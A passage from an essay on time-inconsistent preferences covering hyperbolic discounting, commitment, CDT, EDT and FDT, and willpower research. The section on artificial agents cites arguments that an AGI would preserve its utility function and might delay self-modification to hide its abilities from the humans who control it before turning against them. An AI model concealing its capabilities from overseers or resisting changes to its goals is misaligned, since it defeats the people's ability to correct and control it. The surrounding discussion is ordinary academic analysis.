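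1/(1+t+m),

where m is the number of days since the change. As a date gets one day closer, t falls by one and m rises by one, so the weight on that date never changes.

If the agent makes the change on Monday, it no longer reverses its choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday:

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's self | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday's self without the change | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |
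| Tuesday's self with the change (m = 1) | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |

The agent also becomes more patient as time passes. On the day of the change, waiting one more day halves the value of a reward. A month later, it reduces the value by about 3%, and a year later by about 0.3%.

The effect on the example agent is more sudden. If it freezes its weights on Thursday, it permanently gives that Thursday a weight of 1 and every later day a weight of 0.45, so from Friday onwards it treats all remaining days alike. It still signs the first contract on Thursday, but on Friday it values the loan at −24.75, as Thursday's self did, and refuses it.

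Ahmed objected to growing patience, arguing that the length of someone's past shouldn't affect how much they care about their future. Podgorski finds this objection weak in *Rationality and Time Bias*. Someone can think growing patience is permissible without claiming that a long past is a reason for it. People also change other preferences, such as when they come to care less about a career and more about their family, and few would call them irrational for it.

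Podgorski also discusses Brian Hedden's view that the requirements of rationality apply only to a self at a single time. On that view, no rule requires Friday's self to discount as Thursday's self did, so becoming more patient breaks no rule. But this defence also weakens the case for the repair, because the sure loss results from choices by two selves, neither of whom is irrational alone.

Today's self has a clear motive to freeze its weights. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an AGI would usually try to preserve its utility function, because with different goals it would do less to achieve its present ones. He made an exception for changes that improve how others behave. An agent open to blackmail, for example, might gain by visibly making itself dislike paying. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the exception to later selves, who are in some sense other agents. In their view, an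 agent can't be content for its later self to divide resources in a way it now objects to, because the weights that make it object are part of what it now wants.

Freezing changes the utility function's formula, because the agent used to work out each weight from the delay alone and now also needs to know m. It leaves today's ranking of dated rewards as it was and makes the agent keep that ranking tomorrow, when it would otherwise have had a different one. Freezing is therefore a repair to the utility function, since the later self refuses the loan only because it no longer wants it.

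### Why an artificial agent might not make the change

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences inconsistent, at least for a while. The simplest is that it may be unable to change them. Its creators might have blocked edits to its utility function because they believed they had already aligned it with human needs. This safeguard would also preserve an inconsistency they had built in by mistake.

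An AGI that could change its utility function might not want to. It might directly dislike altering its own goals, or removing one conflict might mean giving up something else it values. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this with someone who wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes coming second to strangers. The suitor could lose this dislike only by no longer minding neglect, and might prefer to keep it.

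Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that, besides making ordinary commitments, an AGI could control its later self by reducing that self's intelligence or corrupting the information that reaches it. The later self would then know what the earlier one wanted, and that the earlier one was better at making decisions, so it might follow the earlier self's plan to avoid a serious mistake. This would be dangerous if something happened that the plan didn't cover.

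Two of the reasons concern timing. An AGI that meant to turn against its human controllers might delay the change to hide its ability to modify itself. It might also have something more urgent to do, because the universe is expanding and spending even a few nanoseconds on the edit would put some resources permanently out of its reach.

Present bias could also delay the repair through ordinary procrastination. If the edit has an immediate downside, a naive agent may keep putting it off, as it did with the library fine.

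The last reason comes from relativity. The frozen weights depend on elapsed time, and two clocks can measure different amounts of it if one travels very fast or spends time near a black hole. An AGI might freeze its weights and then send a copy of itself on a fast journey. If ten days pass at home and only one passes for the copy, then when they meet, m is 10 for the original and 1 for the copy. If both are offered 16 today or 20 tomorrow, the original waits because it values the options at 1.45 and 1.67, while the copy takes the 16 because it values them at 8 and 6.67. A later self that disliked its frozen weights might even choose a journey for its effect on m. These problems would matter little to an agent that stayed on Earth.

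### Whether one self may overrule the others

Freezing ends the conflict between selves by letting one of them win. This is clearest in the runner's case, where the result depends on when the agent freezes its weights. The payoffs below use the preferences that Monday's and Tuesday's selves would have had without freezing.

| Day of the freeze | What the runner does | Monday's self | Tuesday's self |
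|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | Trains on both days | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | Skips Monday, trains on Tuesday | 1.5 | −4.5 |
| Tuesday | Skips both days | −0.3 | −3 |

If Monday's self makes the change, it skips its own session and leaves Tuesday's self to train. This is the best outcome for Monday's self and the worst for Tuesday's, who would have been better off with no repair. The change works like a lock that binds only later selves, except that the agent doesn't have to pay anyone to enforce it.

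Monday's self also seems to apply a double standard, because it acts on its preference for its own day while removing the same preference from all later selves. Podgorski outlines an argument that would make this incoherent. According to this argument, discounting in a certain way commits an agent to endorsing the same attitude in its later selves, and no rational agent can endorse a pattern of attitudes that makes it exploitable.

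Podgorski sees promise in this argument but doubts that anyone has explained what "endorse" means in it. If it means wanting to have the same attitude later, the argument fails. The example agent favours today and is indifferent between all later days. It should therefore want to be neutral a year from now, because a neutral later self will do more of what the agent wants now.

The main reply to the charge of unfairness is that the agent must adopt some standpoint to be consistent. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that two selves who weigh the same dates in different ratios will disagree in some cases, so at least one of them has to give way. Without a repair, each self overrules the others on its own day, and the agent signs both contracts as a result.

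This shows that consistency needs a single list of weights, but not that the weights should be those of whichever self makes the change. Podgorski reports a related point by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. Every self may prefer some other pair of choices to the exploited pair, but no replacement *preferences* are better by every self's standards in every situation. An agent with no time bias avoids exploitation, but when offered a single choice between 5 units of pleasure now and 10 in a month, it will wait, even though its biased self would have wanted the 5.

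A defender of freezing might add that nobody is left to complain, because after the change the Tuesday self that would have wanted to skip training never exists, and the one that does exist is content to train. This defence is weak if selves are like separate people, because it would also allow people to rewrite a neighbour's preferences for their own benefit, as long as the neighbour was happy afterwards.

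A better answer is to have a self with less at stake make the change. Sunday's self weights Monday, Tuesday and Saturday equally, so it has no reason to favour either runner, and both train if it makes the change. For a hyperbolic discounter, the day before may be too late. With weights of 1/(1+t), the runner would have to freeze the weights at least a week before Monday's session for both selves to train. A designer could avoid the problem more easily by choosing the weights before switching the agent on, and Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose consistent preferences from the start.

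### When constant preferences are not enough

An agent can value the same things every day and still accept a sure loss. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows this with a buyer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and wants as much money as possible.

In the first case, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take at most one. Yesterday the seller predicted the choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

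Whichever box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller was wrong. The purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, which is worse than buying nothing.

A CDT buyer evaluates each box using the probabilities held before choosing, because the choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted the purchase of box 1, of box 2, or of neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The buyer therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from at least one box, and buys it. Once the buyer has paid, the choice is evidence that the box is probably empty, and the buyer regrets it.

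This is only an expected loss, since the buyer sometimes wins $3. The seller could try to make it certain by offering to reverse the purchase for a small fee, but a buyer who foresaw this might not buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead add a choice before the sale. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20.

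| | Tuesday's self would buy a box | Tuesday's self would buy nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's self pays to cancel | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Monday's self doesn't pay | −$0.25 on average | $0 |

Monday's self knows that Tuesday's self will buy a box. It treats that purchase like any other event it can't control and expects to lose $0.25 from it, so it pays the $0.20. This is a sure loss, because the buyer could have refused both offers and kept the money.

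The two selves aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, since paying is the better choice for Monday's self only if Tuesday's self would buy. They agree about what is valuable but disagree about the chance that the box the agent buys will contain money, which Monday's self puts at 25% and Tuesday's self at 50% or more. Freezing the discount function or making it exponential would change nothing. Making the buyer dislike boxes worth more than $2 would stop this sale, but the seller could put more money in the boxes or sell something else.

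Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an agent that used evidential decision theory (EDT) on Monday would also pay if it knew it would use CDT on Tuesday, so Monday's decision theory isn't the cause of the loss.

### How causal decision theorists can reply

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance, which answers a defender of CDT who might doubt that anyone can predict the buyer well enough. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit on average by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in a box instead of $3. With 55% accuracy and $2.10 in the box, the buyer still expects to gain at least 5 cents but actually loses 5.5 cents on average.

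Many people are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. Anyone who has the code of a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never strictly better than taking the box that looks best, so some CDT buyers won't do it. If the seller can see the coin and empties both boxes whenever the buyer uses it, no CDT buyer will toss it.

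Another reply is that the case is too strange to matter, and that judging CDT by it is like testing how well a car drives underwater. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the standard case for comparing CDT with its rivals. In that problem, an agent can take just an opaque box or both the box and a visible $1,000, and a predictor has put $1,000,000 in the box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000. CDT recommends taking both. A theory for predictable agents such as computer programs should also cover such cases. Still, these offers threaten a buyer only if the buyer meets a good predictor, whereas an adversary needs only a contract and a discount function to exploit the example agent.

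Some defenders might accept the loss, arguing that an agent's view of a choice can reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box if it could do so before the prediction, but afterwards it takes both. Its view changes because it can affect what goes into the box only before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new, so the change of view is harder to justify.

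The remaining defences modify CDT while trying to keep its central idea. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider three of them:

- **Ratifiability.** The buyer makes only choices that would still look best after learning that it was going to make them. None of the three options passes. Once the buyer expects to take one box, the other looks better, and once it expects to take neither, both look worth buying.
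- **Policies.** On Tuesday, the buyer follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday, which is to refuse both offers. This prevents the sure loss, but the buyer still takes a box when there is no Monday offer. It is also unclear what should happen if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes Monday's choice for him.
- **Several sets of probabilities.** The buyer considers more than one view of what is in the boxes and judges each option by the view that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty on some view, so the buyer takes neither. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

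The third modification seems the most promising, since it stops both losses and keeps CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem. But the buyer can no longer judge each option by a single set of probabilities, which is a large change to the textbook theory.

A defender can also abandon CDT. An EDT buyer treats choosing a box as evidence that the box is probably empty, so it values either purchase at −$0.25 and buys nothing. It expects this on Monday, so it has no reason to pay the $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the first case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. However, other trades can exploit EDT.

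## Repair by treating today's choice as a sign of later ones

The runner could think about training the way an EDT buyer thinks about the seller's boxes. Skipping today's session is evidence that the runner will skip later ones, which today's self cares about.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that ordinary willpower works roughly like this. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, tries to explain how someone can resist a temptation while paying full attention to it, without a lock and without any special faculty of will. The explanation has four steps:

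1. The agent groups similar choices together. Tonight's drink becomes one of many occasions on which it could get drunk.
2. It reads the present choice as a test case. What it does tonight is good evidence of what it will do on the other occasions.
3. It adds the predicted later choices to tonight's comparison. On one side is a drink. On the other are all the sober weeks that it would expect if it refused and wouldn't expect if it gave in.
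4. The prediction affects the choice, and the choice then changes the prediction. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, names the process after this loop.

The second step matters most, because without it the agent would drink tonight and plan to be sober from tomorrow, which looks better than either drinking every week or never drinking again. The forum post *On Defecting On Yourself* retells Ainslie's example of a sober alcoholic who is tempted by one final binge. After it, he finds it harder to believe he will stop tomorrow, because tomorrow's self will be much like the one who just gave in.

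Ainslie describes this as a modified version of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When two countries or firms face each other repeatedly, each may cooperate for fear that the other will retaliate. A later self has no wish to punish an earlier one, but if it has seen the earlier one give in, it may conclude that its own restraint would be wasted and give in too.

### The sum for the example agent

Suppose the runner has many sessions before the race and the payoffs are unchanged. Today's self gains 1.5 by skipping today and loses 1.8 for each later session the runner skips. Training today is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the expected number of later skipped sessions by more than 1.5/1.8, or about 0.83.

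| Later sessions | Required fall in the chance of skipping each one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83 percentage points |
| 2 | 42 |
| 5 | 17 |
| 10 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 2.8 |

With ten sessions left, the runner might expect a 20% chance of skipping each one if it trains today and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Training today then means expecting one fewer skipped session, which is worth 1.8, so the runner trains. If the 30% were 27%, the difference would be only 0.7 of a session, worth 1.26, and the runner would skip today.

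Repetition can also help with the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. When this choice came up only once, Tuesday's self had no reason to wait. If it comes up every week, Tuesday's self still loses 2.5 by waiting, but it values waiting on each later Tuesday at 6.3. Waiting today is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of waiting on even one later Tuesday by more than about 40 percentage points.

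An exponential discounter gets nothing from this reasoning, because its selves already agree.

Ainslie argues that a present-biased discount function doesn't explain the effect well either. With the hyperbolic weights 1/(1+0.9t), a reward of 10 that arrives in 10 days is worth 1 today, and a series of four such rewards, arriving after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, is worth 2.15. Exponential weights that also value the first reward at 1 value the series at only 1.11. Extending the series to ten rewards raises its value to 3.08 for the hyperbolic discounter but leaves it at 1.11 for the exponential one. Adding β to weights that fall this fast doesn't make distant rewards count for more, so a long series is still worth little more than a single reward.

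The example agent avoids this problem because its weights don't fall after the first day. It values the same four rewards at 18. Ainslie grants that an agent who already cares this much about distant days could use its present choice as a test case, but he thinks that people are born impatient about every delay and have to learn patience somehow. That is a fair objection to a theory of human willpower, but it doesn't apply to an agent that simply has these weights.

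Ainslie admits that, under the theory, knowing an agent's incentives is no longer enough to predict what it will do. Suppose the runner believes that it will skip all ten later sessions if it skips today, and none if it trains. Training then avoids a loss of 18 in exchange for a loss of 1.5. If it instead believes that it will skip most of them whatever it does today, training avoids no later loss, so it skips, and its belief turns out to be right. To escape this, the agent has to believe that today's choice is a test case, and merely deciding that it is one isn't enough.

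### When a lapse causes later lapses

Today's choice might go together with later ones because it changes what the later selves do, or it might only reveal what they were going to do anyway. A CDT agent takes account of what the choice changes but not of what it reveals.

In Bénabou and Tirole's *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), a lapse causes later ones. The agent is present-biased, doesn't know how strong its own willpower is, and remembers what it did better than why. The later self of a runner who skipped Monday's run remembers skipping it, but not how tired the runner was or how tempting the sofa looked, so it takes the lapse as a sign of weakness. Today's self knows this will happen, so it protects the agent's reputation with itself.

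A small example shows why the reputation matters. A project takes 2 units of effort today and 4 tomorrow, and brings a reward of 10 next week if the agent finishes it. The agent isn't sure whether tomorrow it will weight the reward at 0.45 or 0.35. At 0.45 the reward counts as 4.5, which exceeds the 4 units of effort, so the agent finishes, but at 0.35 it counts as only 3.5, so the agent gives up and the first day's effort is wasted.

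Today's self counts the 2 in full and values the rest of a finished project at 0.45 × (10 − 4) = 2.7, so it should start only if it is more than 2 / 2.7, or about 74%, sure of finishing. If a lapse lowers its confidence from 80% to 70%, it stops starting such projects, including those it would have finished. An earlier self values each finished project at 0.45 × (10 − 2 − 4) = 1.8, so it loses more from missing a few of them than the 1.5 it gains from a lapse.

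CDT recommends abstaining here because a lapse has bad effects. The agent keeps the same utility function and decision theory, and only the payoff table changes. Lapsing no longer dominates abstaining, because it changes what the later selves do, so the selves are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

The model depends on forgetting. If the later self remembered exactly how strong the temptation was, it would learn nothing new from the lapse. An agent that could look up its own discount function would have no reputation to protect. Bénabou and Tirole find that self-control increases with confidence, and that it is greater when the situation will come up again and when the agent is more likely to be reminded of its lapses. So it helps the agent to keep an honest diary of them.

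They also find that an early period of outside control makes the agent less likely to trust itself later. This is a drawback of locks beyond their price. If the bank stops the agent from borrowing for a year, the agent learns very little about what it would have done with an open account.

People follow rules that nobody else enforces. In one survey that Bénabou and Tirole cite, 37% of respondents set themselves a detailed spending budget, and 45% of those said they would spend much more without it. Bénabou and Tirole think self-reputation keeps such people from, for example, spending the rent money on other things, though they acknowledge that no study had tested this directly.

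Some experiments suggest that willpower grows with exercise. In one, people who kept up a two-month fitness programme did better on laboratory tests of self-control. If willpower does grow this way, a CDT runner has another reason to train. A popular rival theory treats willpower as a limited resource that runs down with use, so that training today would make the runner *more* likely to skip tomorrow. Bermúdez describes the experiment that made this theory famous, in which students who had to eat radishes instead of fresh cookies gave up sooner on a difficult puzzle. A later replication across many laboratories found little evidence of the effect.

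### When a lapse is only a sign

Now suppose the runner forgets each session completely, so today's choice can't affect its confidence or habits. Only a stable temperament connects its choices. The runner thinks it is equally likely to be steady, skipping 35% of the time, or unsteady, skipping 65%.

If it skips today, it should become 65% confident that it is unsteady. Its forecast chance of skipping each later session is then 0.65 × 65% + 0.35 × 35% = 54.5%. If it trains today, that chance is 45.5%. Over ten later sessions, the difference adds up to 0.9 of a session, just above the 0.83 it needs.

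An EDT runner therefore trains, while a CDT runner skips because its temperament is already fixed. A steady runner will skip an average of 3.5 of the next ten sessions and an unsteady one 6.5, whatever the runner does today, so skipping today gains 1.5 in either case.

This has the structure of Newcomb's problem. The gain of 1.5 corresponds to the visible $1,000, and the runner's temperament corresponds to the contents of the opaque box. The EDT runner's weights are still 1 and 0.45, and it would still enjoy resting, but it turns down the gain because taking it would be a sign of how it will choose later. Ahmed connects Ainslie's work with the literature on Newcomb's problem in *Self-Control and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2018).

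In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed defends the same reasoning between two people. Alice and Bob can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000. If Alice is even slightly like Bob, her choice is some evidence of his. Ahmed calculates that she should leave the money if she thinks Bob is more than 50.05% likely to choose as she does. Two selves of one agent will usually be more alike than Alice and Bob. But the runner has much less at stake relative to the temptation, so the runner's case needs a stronger correlation.

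The causal theorist objects that the runner is only managing the news, because training is a sign of being steady but doesn't make the runner steady. The usual reply is that agents who reason evidentially end up better off. If all of the runner's selves reason this way and train, each self with enough sessions ahead of it does better by its own weights than if they all skipped. The causal theorist will answer, also correctly, that any one of them could have done better still by skipping. This is the original dispute about the prisoner's dilemma, and making the players selves of one person doesn't settle it.

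People do act to get good signs about things they can't change. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which people held a hand in very cold water. Those led to believe that tolerating the pain was a sign of a good heart condition kept the hand in longer, and those led to believe that it was a sign of a bad one took it out sooner. Neither response could affect the condition of their hearts. The result supports Ainslie's claim that people read their own choices as test cases, but it gives little reason to do so.

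### Experiments on bundled choices

Ainslie's theory predicts that people will be more patient when they make a whole series of choices at once, and also when they choose one at a time but treat the current choice as a sign of how they will choose later. Experimenters can test these two predictions separately.

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the theory on undergraduates in 2001. They used an auction to find the smallest early payment that each student preferred to a larger, later one. Some students then made five such choices, several days apart, while others chose once for all five, with the payments arriving on the same dates. Ainslie reports that a much higher proportion of students took the larger, later payments when choosing all at once, and that the pattern was the same with slices of pizza instead of money.

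The example agent would behave this way too. Faced with 16 today or 30 tomorrow, it takes the 16. If it must make one choice now that covers the same pair in each of five weeks, it values the early payments at 16 + 4 × 7.2 = 44.8 and the late ones at 5 × 13.5 = 67.5, so it chooses the late ones. The result is therefore evidence against exponential discounting, but it doesn't show that people's weights follow a hyperbola.

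Distrust of the experimenter could also make bundled choices look more patient, even in someone who discounts exponentially. Harrison and Lau argue in *Is the evidence for hyperbolic discounting in humans just an experimental artefact?* that experiments on people often fail to control for whether participants trust the experimenter to pay later. A student who doubted that would prefer cash today. But in a series of five, most of the smaller payments also come in the future, so the same doubts would favour them less.

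That kind of distrust is less likely to explain how rats choose. In 2003 Ainslie and John Monterosso let rats choose between a small amount of sugar water soon and a larger amount later. When the two options were close in value, the rats chose the larger amount more often if one choice settled the next three trials than if they chose trial by trial. Ainslie takes this to show that the effect comes from the discount curve and not from culture or sophisticated reasoning.

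But these comparisons test only the first prediction. A student who chooses for all five occasions at once has made a commitment that next week's self can't change. The runner has to choose afresh each day, so today's self could skip and leave the training to the other days' selves. Bénabou and Tirole read Kirby and Guastello's study as also supporting a link between separate decisions, in which people resist because they fear that giving in now would mean giving in again. The repair needs that link, and the experiments with rats can't test it.

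### How the evidence runs out

The repair depends on today's choice being news about something that today's self cares about. It can stop being news in several ways.

The last self has no successor, so skipping the final session gains 1.5 and gives no evidence about later sessions. The runner therefore skips it. If the runner can foresee this, the choice at the previous session gives no evidence about the final one, so the runner skips that session too. The same reasoning extends back to the first session, as it does against cooperation in a game repeated a known number of times. EDT therefore doesn't help the original runner, who has one session on Monday and one on Tuesday, if that runner understands the situation.

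Real agents often don't know which occasion will be the last, or how they will behave when it comes. The runner may also go on to train for other races. In these cases the agent can still learn from today's choice, and the argument from the last session doesn't apply.

Too much evidence about the past is also a problem, because the more choices the agent remembers, the less one more changes its forecast. Suppose the runner starts by treating every rate of skipping from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n remembered sessions, running today rather than skipping raises its forecast chance of running at each later session by 1/(n+3). This is 33 percentage points on the first day, but only 7.7 after ten sessions, which is less than the 8.3 that the runner needs when ten more are to come. It might then skip *because* it has a good record, reasoning that one lapse would hardly change its forecast.

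The runner would avoid this problem if it believed that it was either someone who never skips or someone who skips half the time. A long clean record would make the runner almost certain that it never skips, but a single lapse would refute that. Its forecast of skipping would then jump from almost 0 to 50%, however long the record. Similarly, Ainslie observes that people's strongest commitments feel like traits of character ("I am not the kind of person who gets drunk") and are also the ones that a single lapse damages most.

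Self-knowledge can also remove the correlation. Ahmed's book discusses a standard example in which a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend that Susan, who enjoys smoking, give it up, since smoking would be a sign of the lesion. But a realistic lesion would work by making her want to smoke. If she already knows how much she wants to, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. EDT then implies, as CDT does, that she may as well smoke.

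The same reasoning applies to the runner whose temperament affects its choice only through the appeal of the sofa. If the runner feels a strong appeal, it already knows that it is probably unsteady. If it is certain of this, it expects to skip 65% of later sessions whether or not it trains today, so it skips today's session too. Introspection has removed its only reason to train, and it would have been better protected against skipping if it had known itself less well.

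Ahmed doesn't think this defence removes every such correlation. Alice and Bob may also reason alike or carry out their decisions in similar ways, and Alice can't observe these similarities just by noticing what she wants. Selves are alike in this way too. If next week's self will consider the same argument with the same numbers, finding the argument convincing today is a sign that it will be convincing next week. How far an agent can rely on this sign depends on how it handles predictions of its own reasoning.

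### Rules that harden or collapse

An agent that uses its choices as test cases has to decide which choices belong together, and a tempted agent will look for exceptions. An alcoholic may reason that drinking on New Year's Eve is not a sign that she will drink during the rest of the year. But she could reason the same way about her birthday, as Ainslie points out, and about someone else's birthday, and about Saturdays.

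Ainslie thinks this is why it is easier to give something up than to cut down. A smoker can draw a clear line between some smoking and none. Dieters have no such line, because nobody can stop eating and one diet can always replace another. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually stopped for good, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept the weight off. Those figures fit the theory, though hunger and nicotine addiction differ in many other ways.

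Bright lines can also lead to bad choices. Suppose the runner has a sprained ankle, so training today would not improve its fitness. Skipping would bring the usual 6 with no harm on Saturday, and none of its selves would object. But the runner trains on the bad ankle anyway, because it fears that later selves will remember only that it skipped and will then skip the next ten sessions, which it values at −18.

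Bénabou and Tirole derive behaviour like this from their model and connect it with miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. The agent is so afraid of appearing weak to itself that it treats trivial decisions as tests. They find this more likely when confidence is low and when excuses are hard to verify. A sprain that a doctor has confirmed is therefore a safer reason to rest than a feeling of tiredness. An observer may even think the agent cares more about the future than the present, although its discount function is still just as biased towards the present.

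Some people seem to know that they have this problem. Bénabou and Tirole describe experiments by Kivetz and Simonson in which people chose in advance which prize they would take if they won a draw. About 25% chose a massage, a fine meal or a similar luxury over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on things like rent. When the alternative to cash was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash.

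The mechanism can sustain bad habits as well as good ones. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes someone with a terror of poisoned food. Testing one more meal is always worth the effort for the peace of mind it brings, but a lifetime of testing is not. The best plan would be to test today's meal and never test again, but after testing today's meal, the person can't believe they will stop. The post concludes that the only stable patterns are to test every meal or to test none. That is too strong if people can settle on a rule in between, such as testing only in restaurants, but the example still shows how a bad precedent can keep itself going.

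The same feature makes a rule fragile. Before the first lapse, the runner has 18 at stake each day and trains easily. After that lapse, the runner may expect to skip most later sessions whether or not it trains today, and then it has nothing at stake. The rule may then stop working, because it depends on the runner expecting to keep training. A commitment with a penalty of 1.6 would still work the day after the lapse.

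### The two contracts

The two contracts over Friday and Saturday are a hard case for this repair because Friday's self already knows that Thursday's self signed the first one. Friday's self regards that as bad news, worth −10, but refusing the loan can't make it any less likely that the agent signed yesterday. Signing the loan gains Friday's self 2.75, so an EDT agent signs it, just as a CDT agent does.

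EDT doesn't help Thursday's self either if the adversary will offer the loan in any case. Thursday's self already expects Friday's self to sign, and refusing the first contract would give it no reason to expect otherwise, so it signs too. Ahmed notes that Alice likewise accepts both of her trades even if she foresees them.

A bad memory could help. If Friday's self had forgotten whether it signed the first contract, signing the loan might be evidence that it had. Under EDT, it should refuse the loan if signing raised the probability that it had signed the first contract by more than 27.5 percentage points. The adversary can prevent this by showing Friday's self the paperwork.

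The agent is in a much better position if the adversary comes back every week. Friday's self gains 2.75 from this week's loan but values each later loan at −24.75, so it should refuse if doing so lowers the expected number of later loans by more than 0.11. With ten more weeks left, that means lowering the probability of each later loan by an average of only 1.1 percentage points. If the agent refuses the loans, it can keep signing the first contract, paying $55 every Friday for $100 every Saturday, with no sure loss.

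Repeating the trades is a mistake for an adversary facing an agent that treats its choices as test cases, though the critic in the LessWrong discussion supposed that repetition would let the adversary extract any amount. The adversary would do better to exploit the agent only once, announce that its offer is final, or make each week's loan look like a different kind of transaction so that the agent doesn't group them together.

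### Trades against EDT

An agent that adopts EDT for the sake of self-control might become exploitable in some new way. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius proposed an example in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Mary can bet on either team before each game:

| | Red Sox win | Yankees win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Red Sox | 2 | −1 |
| Bet on the Yankees | −2 | 1 |

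Just before each bet, a perfect predictor tells Mary whether she will win or lose it. If she hears that she will win, she expects to gain 2 by betting on the Red Sox or 1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose 1 on the Red Sox or 2 on the Yankees. If she follows EDT, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of 0.7 a game. Someone who ignored the predictor and always bet on the Yankees would gain an average of 0.7.

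In this example, a favourite argument for EDT counts against it. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, and they can ask CDT's followers why they aren't rich. Here, the people who bet on the Yankees can ask Mary the same question.

Ahmed accepts that EDT would have Mary bet this way, but denies that the two cases are parallel, because average results are a good guide only for someone with no more specific information. Suppose that people are ill in 90% of the weeks when they go for a medical check-up, and in only 10% of the weeks when they don't. If you have been fainting all weekend, you shouldn't stay at home just because people who do so are usually well. You already know that you are probably ill, and the check-up will help. In Ahmed's view, the predictor's announcement is like the fainting, so once Mary has heard it, she should no longer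 base her bet on the two teams' long-run record.

The comparison is only partly convincing, because what Mary hears depends on how she will bet, whereas your fainting doesn't depend on whether you will go to the doctor. She hears "lose" nine times out of ten because she backs the Red Sox. If she always backed the Yankees, she would hear "win" nine times out of ten.

Mary loses only on average, since she wins whenever the Red Sox do. But someone could also sell her earplugs to block out the announcement. Before the announcement, she expects to lose 0.7 if she hears it and to gain 0.7 if she doesn't, because she would then back the Yankees. She would therefore pay 0.20 for the earplugs. Whoever wins the game, she ends up 0.20 worse off than if she had listened and backed the Yankees anyway.

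## Repair by choosing a policy instead of an act

EDT fails against the two contracts because Friday's self already knows what Thursday's self did, so its choice can't give it any new evidence about that. But if the agent is sophisticated, Thursday's self predicts what Friday's self will do and acts on that prediction. If Friday's self then reasons as predicted, the same reasoning has shaped the choices on both days.

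Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* explains this kind of connection with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, that both multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows, because both depend on the result of the same calculation, even though neither calculator affects the other. Under TDT, and later FDT, an agent treats its choice like the result of that calculation.

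### FDT and the two contracts

Suppose the adversary will offer the loan on Friday whatever happens, which is the case where foresight made no difference. The later self sees what the earlier self did before it chooses, so it can have a policy about how to respond. Two policies matter most:

- **Always sign the loan.** The earlier self gets −24.75 if it refuses the first contract and −4.5 if it signs, so it signs. The later self ends up with −7.25.
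- **Refuse the loan only if the earlier self refused the first contract.** The earlier self gets 0 if it refuses and −4.5 if it signs, so it refuses. The later self ends up with 0.

(Always refusing the loan would be worse for the later self than either, because the earlier self would sign the first contract and leave it with −10.)

Under FDT, the later self therefore follows the second policy, but this is hard to do on Friday, because the earlier self has already refused the first contract and signing the loan would gain the later self a certain 2.75. A CDT or EDT self would sign. An FDT self refuses because, if its procedure led it to sign, the earlier self would have foreseen this on Thursday and signed the first contract. Refusing the loan is causally dominated, meaning that another act has better effects whatever the rest of the world is like. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein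 and Soares, 2020) presents a case in which the best act is also causally dominated.

The same policy helps the runner with one session on Monday and one on Tuesday, whom EDT couldn't help. If Tuesday's self trains only when Monday's self did, Monday's self gets 0 by training and −0.3 by skipping, so it trains. Tuesday's self then gives up 1.5 by training too. But if it were the kind of self that skips, Monday's self would have skipped as well, and Tuesday's self would have got −3. Tuesday's self therefore has a reason to train even though no later session depends on it, so cooperation doesn't fail in the last session and then in the one before it.

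FDT doesn't help with a single choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, because Monday's self has no choice to make. It also doesn't help when the pleasure of skipping a session is 7, because Monday's self then prefers that both selves skip.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

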